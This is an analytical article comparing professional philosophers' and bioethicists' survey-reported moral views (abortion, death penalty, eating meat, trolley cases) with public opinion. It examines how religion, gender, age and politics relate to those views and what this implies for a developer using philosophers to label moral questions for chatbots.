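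Philosophers' and the public's views on capitalism and socialism are also hard to compare. Pollsters often ask whether people have a favorable view of each, but a person can view both favorably, whereas most philosophers chose one. The closest item in the Pew surveys concerns being extremely rich, "for example, having billions of dollars". Only 18% of Americans called that morally wrong, as did 29% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. This hints at a large gap between philosophers and the public, but many socialists object to capitalism without thinking that each billionaire is doing wrong.

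### How much of the gap religion accounts for

If philosophers judged like other people of the same religious outlook, their secular skew would predict their verdicts. The Pew figures allow a rough test. Suppose that theist philosophers judge like American Christians, atheist philosophers like American atheists, and the rest like American agnostics. In the Pew survey, 59% of Christians, 11% of atheists and 19% of agnostics called abortion wrong. The predicted share of philosophers is then

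0.189 × 59% + 0.669 × 11% + 0.140 × 19% ≈ 21%.

The table repeats the calculation for capital punishment and meat.

| Share who call it wrong | US public | Predicted from philosophers' religious mix | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 47% | 21% | 13% |
| Death penalty | 34% | 45% | 75% |
| Eating meat | 4% | 6% | 45% |

Religion accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on abortion, a quarter of the gap on the death penalty and almost none of the gap on meat. These fractions are approximate because theist philosophers may not resemble American Christians and many respondents were not American, but the difference between abortion and meat is too large to be explained by these problems.

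Politics does not explain the rest of the gap. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 48% called the death penalty wrong and 6% called eating meat wrong. No more than 8% of any religious, political or age group that Evans and Corichi list called eating meat wrong. The formula for the effect of a skew would therefore work fairly well for abortion and fail badly for meat. Something other than religion or party must explain why so many philosophers object to eating meat.

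### Comparisons beyond the United States

The size of the abortion gap depends heavily on which population philosophers are compared with. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys in 25 countries. The answer options were nearly the same as in the American surveys, except that surveys outside the United States used "morally unacceptable" instead of "morally wrong" (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire*, 2026).

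At least half of adults in every Latin American and African country surveyed found abortion unacceptable. In most of the European countries, the vast majority found it acceptable or not a moral issue. Religion alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the share of Christians who found abortion unacceptable varied from 7% in Sweden and 40% in Spain to more than half in the United States, Latin America and Africa. Among Muslims, the share was 93% in Indonesia and a third in Israel.

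Philosophers' 13% would therefore be unremarkable in much of Europe. A panel of philosophers might match a developer's users in Stockholm quite well on abortion, but it would differ from Indonesian Muslims by about 80 percentage points.

The trolley comparison covers more countries but has a weaker sample. Visitors to the website had to choose one of two pictures, whereas philosophers could give other answers, and almost a quarter did so on the switch case. According to PhilPapers, 7.7% were undecided, 6.2% thought there was no fact of the matter and 5.1% found the question too unclear. A few wrote in that switching was "permissible". This was reasonable, because the question was what one *ought* to do, and a person who thinks both choices are allowed has no good answer to that.

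Among philosophers who chose, 83% would divert the trolley and 28% would push the man. The averages for the website's visitors across the 42 countries were 81% and 51%, so philosophers are about as willing to divert the trolley but about 23 points less willing to push the man.

Part of that difference is probably due to who visited the site. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their participants were young, college-educated men. They also cite evidence that acceptance of sacrifice in footbridge-type cases has risen over recent decades and reaches about 45% to 60% among people born after 1990. The philosophers were mostly older, and more of them were born in the 1970s than in any other decade. A representative sample of adults might give answers closer to the philosophers'.

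In all 42 countries, more people would switch than push, so philosophers at least rank the two cases the same way the public does. Americans were among the most willing to sacrifice one person for five, and people in China and Japan were among the least willing. Willingness was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships (r = 0.67 for the switch case, across 23 countries). Awad and colleagues suggest that endorsing such a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which is a bigger disadvantage where friends are hard to replace.

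Philosophers' verdicts on these cases also depend partly on the order of the questions. Among philosophers who would not push the man, 84% of those who saw the switch case first would switch, compared with only 67% of those who saw the footbridge case first. Bourget and Chalmers looked for similar effects across all their other pairs of questions and found only one comparably clear case, so most verdicts are probably more stable. But a developer who shows ethicists a series of related dilemmas should vary the order.

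### Lopsided verdicts and an even split on theory

Despite agreeing this much about particular acts, philosophers disagree about what makes acts right. When Bourget and Chalmers asked about normative ethics, 32.1% accepted or leaned toward deontology, 30.6% toward consequentialism and 37.0% toward virtue ethics, while 18.2% gave another answer. These figures add up to about 118% because respondents could endorse several theories. 19.7% endorsed only deontology, 21.4% only consequentialism and 25.0% only virtue ethics.

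On abortion, by contrast, philosophers who answered "permissible" outnumbered those who answered "impermissible" by about six to one. On capital punishment, those who answered "impermissible" were the majority, by about four to one. Such majorities could not coexist with a three-way split among theories if each theory required its own verdict on these issues.

A panel balanced among the three theories would therefore probably still give lopsided labels on abortion. The balance might show in the panelists' rubrics, but it would do little to represent the view of the 41% to 47% of Americans who think abortion is wrong.

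Philosophers are nearly evenly split on eating animals, 48.0% to 44.9%. They disagree with each other more on this verdict than on any other, and it is also one of the verdicts on which they differ most from the public. A panel can therefore be divided and still be skewed relative to the public, so a developer who treats disagreement among labelers as a sign that they represent a range of views would draw the wrong conclusion about meat.

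### Ethicists and other philosophers

A developer would be more likely to hire ethicists than logicians or historians of philosophy. Bourget and Chalmers compared specialists in each question's area with everyone else, and the next table gives the results most relevant to moral labels. The percentages exclude "other" answers, so they are higher than those given above.

| Answer | Specialists | Share of specialists | Share of other philosophers |
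|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Normative ethics | 48.7% | 37.2% |
| Would switch | Normative ethics | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| Would push | Normative ethics | 24.2% | 29.4% |
| Eating animals is permissible | Applied ethics | 40.6% | 55.1% |
| Human genetic engineering is permissible | Applied ethics | 82.8% | 75.8% |
| Egalitarianism | Social and political philosophy | 70.6% | 53.7% |
| Communitarianism | Social and political philosophy | 22.6% | 38.0% |

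Bourget and Chalmers listed every difference that was statistically significant at the 5% level. With about 100 questions, a handful would pass that test by chance, so the five-point differences on the trolley cases deserve little weight. The differences of 11 to 17 points are much less likely to be due to chance. Abortion and capital punishment are not on the list, which suggests that ethicists' verdicts on them are close to those of other philosophers.

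Hiring ethicists to label the morality of eating meat would move the labels further from public opinion. Roughly 59% of specialists in applied ethics who gave a definite answer thought it wrong to eat animals, compared with 4% of Americans. In an earlier study that Bourget and Chalmers cite, 60% of ethicists rated meat-eating negatively, compared with 45% of other philosophers. Specialists in normative ethics, who work on moral theories, were closer to philosophers as a whole, with 48.7% favoring vegetarianism or veganism compared with 44.9% of all philosophers.

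The same specialists were, if anything, slightly more willing than other philosophers to divert the trolley and kill one person, so their preference for deontology does not imply a belief in absolute rules. Many deontologists accept a death that is a side effect of saving others but reject using someone's death as the means. That distinction separates the switch case from the footbridge case, so a person could consistently answer "switch" and "don't push".

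The political results concern general outlooks rather than verdicts. Egalitarians prioritize equality among citizens, while communitarians stress people's obligations to their community and its traditions. Specialists in political philosophy favor egalitarianism even more than other philosophers do, and communitarianism less. If a developer hired these specialists to label questions about national loyalty or religious schools, communitarian views would be less common on the panel than in the profession. They may also be much less common than among the public, but the polls above don't include a comparable figure for the public.

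### Bioethicists

Many moral questions people bring to chatbots concern illness, pregnancy and death, so a developer might well ask bioethicists to label them. *Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the Views in Bioethics Survey, the largest study of what American bioethicists think. The researchers contacted 1,713 people who had presented at the field's main US conference in 2021 or 2022 or who belonged to a US bioethics training program. Of these, 824 (48%) completed it, about twice the response rate of the philosophers' survey.

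The sample was at least as skewed politically as philosophy. According to Kusterbeck, a journalist who interviewed Pierson, 87% of the bioethicists called themselves at least slightly liberal, 9% moderate and 4.5% at least slightly conservative. About 81% were White, fewer than half belonged to an organized religion, and 61% had a parent with a degree beyond college. The gender balance was quite different from philosophy's. Cranston (2024) notes in *At the Table or On the Menu* that 53% were women and 43% men. Cranston, a physician with conservative religious training in bioethics, took the survey as proof of how far left the field had moved.

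As this makeup would suggest, 87% of the bioethicists called abortion ethically permissible. Other results would be harder to guess from politics. Only 15% thought it permissible to pay people for organs such as kidneys, and Pierson and colleagues found more support for compensating donors among the public. Bioethicists also tended to think that preventing a death matters equally at any age, while the public tends to favor saving the young, so a panel of bioethicists would give less support than the public to a doctor who chose to treat a child before an 80-year-old.

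The most surprising case is medical aid in dying, on which bioethicists were about as permissive as the public, even though their profession is liberal and fairly secular. Some 59% of the bioethicists thought it permissible for clinicians to help patients end their lives on request, while 63% of Americans in the Pew survey had no moral objection to patients ending their lives with a doctor's help. The Pew figure was 76% among Democrats and 87% among people with no religion. The wording may partly explain why bioethicists were less permissive than these groups, because it is possible to accept the patient's choice and still think that doctors should not take part. Bioethicists may also have professional reasons for caution that other liberals lack.

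The survey also shows that answers can depend heavily on the details of a question. While 82% of the bioethicists considered it permissible to select embryos to avoid a somewhat painful medical condition, only 22% would allow selection for traits such as eye color or height. A single question about "genetic selection" would have hidden this 60-point difference, and the philosophers' question about human genetic engineering may hide a similar one.

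In *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) compare these results with their own survey of 200 authors and editors from bioethics journals, some of them probably outside the United States. Of these, 77.5% agreed that medically induced abortion is permissible and 20.5% disagreed, while 73.5% accepted voluntary active euthanasia, in which a doctor ends the patient's life at the patient's request. A larger share than among philosophers, 85.5%, rejected the death penalty as a legal punishment. The wording of this question left less doubt that it concerned the actual practice.

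Two findings suggest that such a panel would not be uniformly progressive. Only 13.5% of the scholars thought it wrong to use any animals in biomedical research, while Americans in Gallup's poll are about evenly divided on medical testing on animals. The wording differs, since a person can object to most animal testing without objecting to all of it, but bioethicists are clearly not stricter than the public on every question about animals. The scholars were also divided on whether to allow puberty blockers for children with gender dysphoria: 35% agreed, 33.5% disagreed, and 31.5% could not say or did not know enough. A majority vote on a question like this would produce a label that depended mostly on who happened to be on the panel.

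### Moral questions the surveys leave out

All these gaps concern questions that the survey designers chose. Bourget and Chalmers included none from non-Western or non-analytic traditions. They wanted multiple-choice questions that at least half of the invited philosophers would recognize, and they found it too difficult to write such questions about those traditions. Because of the recognition requirement, a survey designed this way can reveal little about English-speaking philosophers' views on Confucian duties if few of them know about Confucian ethics.

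The surveys' moral questions mostly concern harm, rights, equality and personal choice. Many people also recognize duties of purity (in sex, food or drink, for example), piety toward God or the dead, respect for authority, and loyalty to kin. The philosophers' survey had no question on whether adultery is wrong, whether a son may refuse to support his elderly parents, or whether mocking a prophet is wrong.

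The public's views on some matters of purity are well documented. Across the 25 countries that Evans and colleagues describe, a median of 77% called extramarital affairs unacceptable. Gambling was unacceptable to 89% of Indonesians and 71% of Italians, and divorce to 65% of Indians. The share who called homosexuality unacceptable ranged from 5% in Germany and Sweden to 96% in Nigeria. That range is far wider than the one for the trolley cases, and there is no comparable figure for philosophers.

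One could guess at the missing figure from the views of other secular people, but this would be no substitute for asking philosophers. In the United States, 52% of adults but only 11% of atheists called viewing pornography wrong, and 39% and 3% said the same of homosexuality. The shares were closer for extramarital affairs, at 90% and 84%. If philosophers resemble American atheists, their labels would be far from the public's on pornography and homosexuality but close on adultery. That seems plausible to me, particularly for homosexuality. However, the same method would have predicted that about 6% of philosophers object to eating meat, when the real figure is 45%.

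The surveys of the public, like those of philosophers, mostly leave out piety and kinship. None of the nine behaviors in the 25-country survey concerns duties to parents, respect for elders or reverence for sacred things. The American list comes a little closer by including spanking children, which bears on parental authority. Spanking is called wrong by 23% of adults and 50% of atheists. Suppose a woman in Lagos asks a chatbot whether she may marry a man after her father has forbidden it. No survey described here shows how many philosophers, or how many of her neighbors, would say yes.

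## Correlational studies of which traits go with which moral views

The estimate that religion explains most of the gap on abortion and almost none of the gap on meat assumed that philosophers judge like other people with the same religious outlook. Correlations among philosophers can test this assumption, because many philosophers have answered questions about both God and abortion. They also show how strongly gender, country, age and politics are associated with moral views. Belief in God is very strongly associated with a few moral verdicts, while the other traits have weaker associations, often with different verdicts.

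### Theists and atheists

Bourget and Chalmers scored answers to the PhilPapers Survey from −2 (reject) to 2 (accept) and calculated the correlation between each pair of answers. Theism and the view that abortion is permissible had a correlation of −0.65, based on 1,016 philosophers. Only five correlations on their list rank higher, and four of those link nearly identical positions, such as believing in God and believing that God designed the universe.

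A correlation is easier to interpret as a gap between two groups. If a share *s* of philosophers has some trait and a share *v* gives some verdict, the gap between those with the trait and those without it is roughly

*r* × √[*v*(1 − *v*) / *s*(1 − *s*)].

When both shares are one half, the gap equals *r*. Of the philosophers who chose between theism and atheism, 22% were theists, and of the philosophers with a definite view on abortion, 86% called it permissible. With these shares, the formula gives a gap of 54 points, with about 44% of theists and 98% of atheists calling abortion permissible. These are rough estimates because the formula treats graded answers as yes or no.

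On these figures, about 56% of theist philosophers object to abortion, close to the 59% of American Christians in the Pew survey. Only 2% of atheist philosophers object, compared with 11% of American atheists, though the philosophers' question covered only the first trimester. So on abortion the assumption works well for theists but slightly understates how permissive atheist philosophers are.

Theism also correlated at −0.38 with accepting human genetic engineering, which implies that about 47% of theists and 85% of atheists consider it permissible. Theists were more likely to think that life has an objective meaning (a correlation of 0.50), a view that could affect how a panelist grades advice to someone in despair.

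Theism is less strongly linked to other moral views. Bourget and Chalmers' list of the strongest correlations between answers goes down to 0.35, and it doesn't pair theism with views on capital punishment, eating animals or either trolley case. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, so their answers give some idea of the pattern. Working in that field correlated at −0.42 with accepting abortion, but only 0.18 with accepting capital punishment and 0.14 with accepting meat-eating. Religion therefore seems to divide philosophers sharply over abortion but only slightly over eating meat, much as it divides the public.

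Knowing that a philosopher is a theist is little help in predicting her views in general. Theism was among the best single predictors of philosophers' other answers, but it explained only 3.5% of the variation in them on average. Even the best set of ten answers that Bourget and Chalmers could find explained just 12%. Most of those answers concern topics such as time and language rather than ethics, but the result gives reason not to treat "the secular outlook" as a single set of views. A developer who adds a theist to a panel can predict her label on abortion well, but her labels on most other topics much less well.

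### Gender, country and age

The correlations for gender and country are far smaller than the one between theism and abortion. The table lists some of the gender and country correlations for moral and political verdicts, the two for theism, and the gaps that the formula implies. The last two columns exclude people who gave "other" answers.

| Trait | Answer | *r* | Respondents | Share with the trait who agree | Share without it who agree |
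|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theist | Abortion is permissible | −0.65 | 1,016 | 44% | 98% |
| Theist | Genetic engineering is permissible | −0.38 | 904 | 47% | 85% |
| Woman | Capitalism | −0.19 | 896 | 18% | 40% |
| Woman | Eating animals is permissible | −0.16 | 1,598 | 38% | 57% |
| Woman | Capital punishment is permissible | −0.15 | 1,045 | 8% | 22% |
| Woman | Would switch the trolley | −0.13 | 1,419 | 73% | 85% |
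| Works in the US | Capital punishment is permissible | 0.14 | 1,059 | 24% | 13% |

Women and men differed by about 20 points on eating meat, although the correlation between gender and that view was only −0.16. The correlation is low partly because only one in five respondents was a woman. A trait that few people have cannot explain much of the variation in a profession, even if those people are quite different from everyone else. The small correlations therefore understate how much gender matters for moral labels.

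Philosophers already object to meat and the death penalty far more often than the American public, and women in philosophy object more often than men. Correcting the gender skew of a panel would therefore probably move its labels on both topics further from American opinion. Gender hardly seems to matter for views on abortion. Bourget and Chalmers listed only correlations with a *p*-value below 0.0001, meaning that chance alone would produce one so strong less than once in 10,000 tries. With about 1,000 respondents, a correlation of 0.12 would pass that test. The list doesn't include a correlation between gender and views on abortion, so the gap between men and women is probably no more than about 10 points.

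Many philosophers work where the death penalty no longer exists, so the overall results showed only that at least 56% of philosophers in the United States reject it. The correlation of 0.14 with country suggests a much higher figure, about 76% of those with a definite view. American philosophers are a little more accepting of executions than their colleagues abroad, but still far less accepting than the American public.

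Nationality had slightly stronger correlations than place of work. Being American had a correlation of 0.18 with accepting capital punishment and −0.13 with accepting abortion. Theism may explain most of the correlation with abortion. American philosophers are more often theists (*r* = 0.15), and theism has a correlation of −0.65 with accepting abortion. If theism were the only reason American philosophers differ on abortion, the expected correlation would be 0.15 × −0.65, or about −0.10.

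The survey could have missed effects of culture on moral judgment, because everyone in it worked in an English-speaking country or had published in English, and some regions had too few respondents to produce a noticeable correlation. If 2% of respondents worked in Asia and differed from everyone else by 40 points on an evenly split question, the correlation would be only 0.11, which would not have made the list with 1,000 respondents. Among the public, Swedes and Indonesians differ greatly over abortion, but we cannot tell from the survey whether philosophers who write in Swedish and Indonesian do too.

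Age was most clearly associated with views on diet. Year of birth correlated at 0.27 with favoring veganism and at −0.24 with thinking it permissible to eat meat, so younger philosophers object to eating meat more often. If philosophers' ages have a standard deviation of about 13 years, a philosopher 13 years younger than average would be roughly 11 percentage points more likely to favor veganism. Younger philosophers were also more likely to see gender and race as social rather than biological. Neither abortion nor capital punishment appears on the list of correlations with year of birth. A company that hires mostly junior academics should therefore expect stricter labels on eating meat but little change on those two topics.

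### Political orientation

The PhilPapers Survey did not ask philosophers whether they were on the left or the right, so the obvious proxy is their answer to its question on capitalism and socialism. Philosophers who favored capitalism were more likely to want to preserve existing gender categories (correlation 0.38) and to regard race as biological (0.37). Those who wanted to preserve gender categories were less likely to accept abortion (−0.42).

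The list does not pair capitalism with abortion or capital punishment, so views on capitalism must correlate with views on each more weakly than 0.35. Views on gender seem to predict a philosopher's view on abortion better than economic views do. But these stand-ins for political orientation are opinions on particular issues, and a libertarian who favors free markets and open access to abortion would look right-wing on one and left-wing on the other.

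In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson (2021) asked philosophers directly about their political orientation. They emailed 3,683 people, mainly at leading philosophy departments, and also recruited through a blog and social media. Their final sample was 314 philosophers, of whom 264 were professors and the rest postdoctoral researchers or graduate students. About 78% were men, 77% worked in the United States and 84% were left of center. Participants answered the 30 questions of the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, then completed short measures of personality, well-being, interest in numbers, religious experience and many other traits.

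The further right philosophers placed themselves, the more likely they were to be political libertarians (*r* = 0.36) and theists (0.32), and the less likely to be egalitarians (−0.26). They were also more likely to think that the mind is not physical (0.29) and that people have a kind of free will incompatible with determinism (0.30). Neither of these last two views is obviously political, but both are common among theists, so religion may account for much of the connection.

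Yaden and Anderson also ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each trait goes with an outcome when the other traits are held constant. The outcome was an "anti-naturalist" outlook, which combined theism, belief in a non-physical mind, belief in the same strong kind of free will, and the view that philosophy should not model itself on natural science. Religiosity had by far the largest coefficient, 0.58, compared with 0.16 for right-leaning politics and 0.14 for religious experience. Gender, age and ethnicity were not significant predictors.

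The coefficient for religiosity is weaker evidence than it looks, because theism is one of the four views it is supposed to predict, so religious philosophers would be expected to score higher. The result for politics does not have this problem, and it suggests that conservative philosophers differ from progressive ones in more than their religion. Yaden and Anderson advise caution. They ran the regression at a reviewer's request, and several of their measures were not designed for it. The four views are also mostly metaphysical, so the regression shows little about how these philosophers would label a moral dilemma.

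### Why one study found no effect of gender or age

Yaden and Anderson reported "limited to no support" for the idea that personality or demographics predict philosophical views. After they corrected for the number of tests, no correlation with gender, age, ethnicity, income or place of work remained significant. These findings are compatible with the PhilPapers results, although the two seem to conflict.

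The 30 questions offered participants 70 possible views, and Yaden and Anderson tested each trait against all of them. At the usual 5% threshold, a trait unrelated to any view would produce three or four "significant" results by chance. To prevent this, they used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests, here 70. With 314 participants, a correlation must then reach about 0.19 to count as significant.

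Most of the PhilPapers correlations for gender and country are weaker than that. If the true correlation between gender and some view were 0.16, a study of this size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it. Yaden and Anderson acknowledge that failing to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Predicts Professional Philosophers’ Views?*, Conor Mayo-Wilson argued that correcting for the number of tests is too skeptical in general. He pointed out that nobody doubts a corn farmer's correlation between pesticide and growth on the grounds that physicists at CERN tested other hypotheses, so it is unclear why the number of tests should matter. One answer is that people who search through 70 results tend to report the most striking ones, while the farmer had a single question in mind. The correction is therefore useful for surprising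 findings, such as the correlation of −0.21 between using psychedelics and believing in objective moral facts, but poorly suited to showing that gender makes no difference.

The choice of questions matters even more, because the 2009 survey did not ask about abortion, capital punishment, eating animals or socialism. Its only question about a concrete moral case was the switch case. Even with a larger sample, Yaden and Anderson could not have found that women object more often to eating animals and capital punishment. Their result mainly concerns abstract positions, such as theories of truth and knowledge, and there is less reason to expect gender to affect those.

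### Personality, reflection and mental imagery

William James, whom Yaden and Anderson quote, wrote that a philosopher's temperament biases him more strongly than any of his objective premises. He contrasted "tender-minded" philosophers, who are religious and optimistic and believe in free will, with "tough-minded" skeptics, who go by facts. If James were right, a panel might be skewed by personality as well as by religion or politics.

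Yaden and Anderson tested part of this idea with preregistered hypotheses. They expected more agreeable and conscientious philosophers to be more anti-naturalist, but the correlations were only 0.07 and 0.06. Theism correlated weakly with agreeableness (0.12), but neither this nor any other personality result was significant under the strict correction. Interest in numerical information was a better predictor, correlating positively with consequentialism (0.22) and negatively with virtue ethics (−0.25). That makes some sense, since consequentialists often have to compare amounts of benefit and harm.

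Byrd (2022), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, looked at a different trait, the tendency to reflect before accepting an intuitive answer. In one of his test questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Byrd ran one study with 594 participants, beginning in 2014, and another with 705 in 2019. About 600 of the 1,299 participants had a PhD in philosophy or were working toward one.

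In the 2019 study, people who gave more correct answers on a new 14-question reflection test were less likely to be theists (*r* = −0.35). They were more likely to favor egalitarianism over libertarianism (0.24) and to turn the trolley (0.19). Test scores had no correlation with whether they preferred deontology or consequentialism.

Byrd then controlled for philosophical training, gender, age, five personality traits, skill with logic and numbers, and a self-reported preference for open-minded thinking. Reflection still predicted views on God, on whether science describes reality, and on what names refer to, but it no longer predicted views on politics or the trolley problem. People who valued open-minded thinking were somewhat more likely to favor turning the trolley (a standardized coefficient of 0.16), and agreeable people were somewhat less likely (−0.10). Neither gender nor age significantly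 predicted any view in this analysis.

Together, these traits explained only about 7% of the variation in answers to the trolley case, so a developer would gain little by giving prospective panelists a personality test. The small effects of agreeableness are also consistent with Yaden and Anderson finding none, since a correlation of 0.10 would have fallen well below their threshold.

Philosophical training had one of the larger effects on political views, with a coefficient of 0.27 in favor of egalitarianism. Some of this may come from the wording, because Byrd gave people without philosophical training a jargon-free version of the questions. Philosophers saw the word "egalitarianism" while laypeople read a description of it, so the two groups were not answering quite the same question.

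In the earlier study, by contrast, gender and country of citizenship predicted some views better than reflection did. The result for country rests on very little data. Byrd compared participants from "WEIRD" countries (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) with those from all other countries, and only 37 of the 594 participants were in the second group. He dropped the question from the second study because he did not expect to recruit enough people to answer it properly.

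*Thinking Differently*, an online study of 1,254 people, extends this research to neurodivergent traits. It measured autism, ADHD, and several differences in mental life, including aphantasia (having little or no visual imagery) and anendophasia (having little or no inner speech). People trained in philosophy reported more inner speech, more ADHD traits, and weaker visual imagery than the general population. Whatever their training, people with stronger visual imagery were less likely to say that switching the trolley is permissible but not obligatory.

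This suggests that a panel of philosophers may include unusually many people who think in words and unusually few who picture the man on the track, a skew that counting party members or women would not reveal. The two groups also differ over an answer that many datasets don't offer. If panelists could choose only between "permissible" and "wrong", those who think switching is optional and those who think it is a duty would give the same label.

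The researchers also trained a program to tell philosophers from other people. It did better when it used the neurodivergent traits than when it used answers to two thought experiments, the trolley case and one about free will. This fits the earlier finding that philosophers and the public hardly differ on the switch version of the trolley case. On that dilemma, at least, philosophers seem to differ from other people more in how they think than in what they conclude.

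### Convictions and demographic traits

Religion and politics include convictions that can serve as premises for moral views, while gender, age and country do not. This difference explains much of the pattern in these studies. Someone who believes that God gives every embryo a soul has a reason to oppose abortion, and someone who believes that the state should do less has a reason to oppose high taxes. Being 60 or Canadian is not a reason for either conclusion. Such traits can affect a person's moral views only indirectly, for example through her experiences or the beliefs of people around her.

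We should therefore expect demographic traits to correlate less strongly with moral verdicts than convictions do, and mainly where those traits go along with relevant convictions or experiences. The figures for American philosophers and abortion fit this explanation well, because the higher share of theists accounts for most of the difference. The link between age and veganism may have a similar explanation if younger philosophers have encountered more arguments about animals, but the correlations alone can't show that.

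The two kinds of trait overlap. Many people acquire a religion from their parents, and pollsters routinely list it beside age and gender. But the −0.65 correlation concerns belief in God, not upbringing or affiliation, so an atheist who grew up in a Catholic family counts as an atheist. A developer who recruited "philosophers from Catholic backgrounds" to represent Catholic moral views might get much the same labels on abortion as before.

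Opposition to abortion is part of the teaching of several religions, so using theism to predict it is a bit like using support for a party to predict support for its policies. The correlation is therefore arguably not much of a discovery about the psychology of philosophers. This matters less for estimating how far a panel's labels lean, since a shortage of theists will make the labels on abortion more permissive whether or not the connection is surprising.

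The convictions also differ in how many moral views they predict. Belief in God correlates strongly with views on abortion and genetic engineering, but only weakly with views on the death penalty and eating meat. The demographic traits correlate with views on eating meat about as strongly as any conviction in these data, at −0.24 for year of birth and −0.16 for being a woman.

### Whether moral theories follow from these traits

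A stronger claim is that philosophers' theoretical commitments, as well as their verdicts, follow from who they are. This holds quite well for metaphysics and religion. Theists tend to reject physicalism about the mind (correlation −0.52) and to believe in free will that is incompatible with determinism (0.45). The claim holds moderately well for political philosophy, where right-leaning philosophers are more often libertarians and less often egalitarians, although these positions are close to political orientations themselves.

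For normative theories, the evidence is much weaker:

- **Gender and age:** None of the three main theories appears on Bourget and Chalmers' lists for gender or year of birth, so any correlation is probably below about 0.12.
- **Country:** Philosophers who work in the United States are slightly less likely to be consequentialists (−0.13).
- **Politics:** Yaden and Anderson found no correlation between political orientation and any normative theory that survived their correction.
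- **Religion:** In the same study, philosophers who reported a profound religious experience were more often virtue ethicists (0.22) and less often consequentialists (−0.21).

Yaden and Anderson's sample of 314 philosophers was small and mostly left-leaning, so they could easily have missed a modest link between politics and moral theory. A strong link is unlikely, because even this sample would have revealed it if conservatives were nearly always deontologists and progressives nearly always consequentialists. A panel's secular skew might slightly reduce its share of virtue ethicists, but a skew in gender, age or party would probably have little effect on its mix of theories.

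The moral theory a philosopher holds predicts some verdicts better than demographic traits do. In the PhilPapers Survey, consequentialism correlated at 0.42 with willingness to push the man off the footbridge. The link is weaker in the switch case, since many deontologists would also turn the trolley. Byrd found correlations of 0.25 and 0.10 between consequentialism and turning it. For cases like the footbridge, where someone must use one person's death to save several more, a developer would learn more about likely labels by asking philosophers which theory they hold than by asking their gender or where they work.

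## Evidence on selection, hostility and training in philosophy

Correlations among philosophers' views do not show how philosophers came to hold them. A selection effect arises when people with certain views enter, stay in or leave a field, and a training effect arises when studying philosophy changes people's views. For example, 45% of philosophers object to eating meat, compared with 4% of Americans. This is some evidence that the arguments against eating meat are good if philosophers changed their minds after studying them, but much weaker evidence if philosophy mostly attracted people who already objected.

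The contrast between selection and training is a little too simple. A graduate student might give up meat because everyone at the department's dinners has, which would be a training effect that doesn't come from argument. Philosophy might also attract people who are unusually good at following arguments, and that selection effect would not discredit their conclusions. Still, it helps to know roughly how much of the skew existed before anyone took a philosophy course.

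### What the views of specialists can show

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, one of the largest differences between specialists and other philosophers was over God. Among respondents who chose a side, 78% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers point out that people's views can influence what they study, that what they study can influence their views, and that their data do not show which happened.

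The size of the gap, though, makes selection a much more plausible explanation than study. Suppose 17% of future philosophers of religion start out as theists, the same share as among other philosophers. Study alone would produce the gap only if about 73% of the atheists who took up the subject became theists. Selection alone would produce it only if theists were about 17 times as likely as atheists to take up the subject. Devout students have an obvious reason to spend a career on arguments about God, and atheists may well prefer to work on something else. Specialists in medieval and Renaissance philosophy, much of which is about God, were also more likely to be theists than other philosophers (*r* = 0.25).

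People's prior beliefs about a subject can also affect what they learn from it. In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) used a qualitative survey of academic philosophers of religion to examine how factors such as upbringing and education influence their work. De Cruz cites earlier evidence that theists in the field respond more favorably than others to arguments for God's existence. A theist and an atheist could therefore read the same articles for 20 years and both become more confident in their original views. Long study would then strengthen the views that selection had brought into the field, and agreement among specialists would be weak evidence of the arguments' quality.

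The same calculation is less helpful for ethics. Specialists in applied ethics object to eating animals more often than other philosophers (59% compared with 45%). Selection could produce this gap if people who object to eating meat were 1.8 times as likely as others to specialize in applied ethics. Training could produce it if about a quarter of those who initially accepted eating meat changed their minds. Both explanations are plausible, but a mixture of the two is more plausible than either alone.

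Decision theory, the study of rational choice, offers stronger evidence of a training effect. In Newcomb's problem, you may take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains a thousand dollars. A predictor who is nearly always right has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she expected you to take it alone. Among philosophers who gave a definite answer, 22.7% of decision theorists would take only the closed box, compared with 46.1% of non-specialists. Hardly anyone arrives at university with a firm view on this puzzle, so people are unlikely to have chosen decision theory because of their answer. Studying the subject, or spending time with others who study it, probably changed many minds. The contrast with religion suggests that selection matters most for questions that people care about before they study philosophy, as many do with abortion.

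### How much philosophers change their minds

Bourget and Chalmers could also follow individuals, because some philosophers answered both their 2009 and 2020 surveys. The table gives this group's answers to the questions most relevant to moral labels. It counts only people who endorsed a single answer, so the shares are lower than some given earlier.

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Theism | 10.1% | 10.7% |
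| Atheism | 78.6% | 77.2% |
| Moral realism (there are moral facts) | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Would switch the trolley | 74.8% | 67.4% |
| Would not switch the trolley | 6.2% | 10.7% |

Bourget and Chalmers measured how much each answer to all 30 questions gained or lost relative to the alternatives. Most of these changes were under two percentage points in 11 years, which they took as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views.

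These are net changes, however, and could hide many individual changes of view. If 10% of the group had become deontologists while another 10% gave up deontology, the total would have stayed the same. There is less room for this with theism, because only 10.7% of the group were theists in 2020, so at most 10.7% could have gone from atheism in 2009 to theism in 2020. The evidence for stability is therefore quite strong for philosophers' views on religion and weaker for their moral theories.

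The switch version of the trolley problem was the only concrete moral case in both surveys, and its answers shifted more than those to any other question, by 5.9 points toward not switching. This gives some reason to doubt that verdicts on cases are as stable as views about God. But generalizing from a single case is risky, particularly one in which few people have any personal stake.

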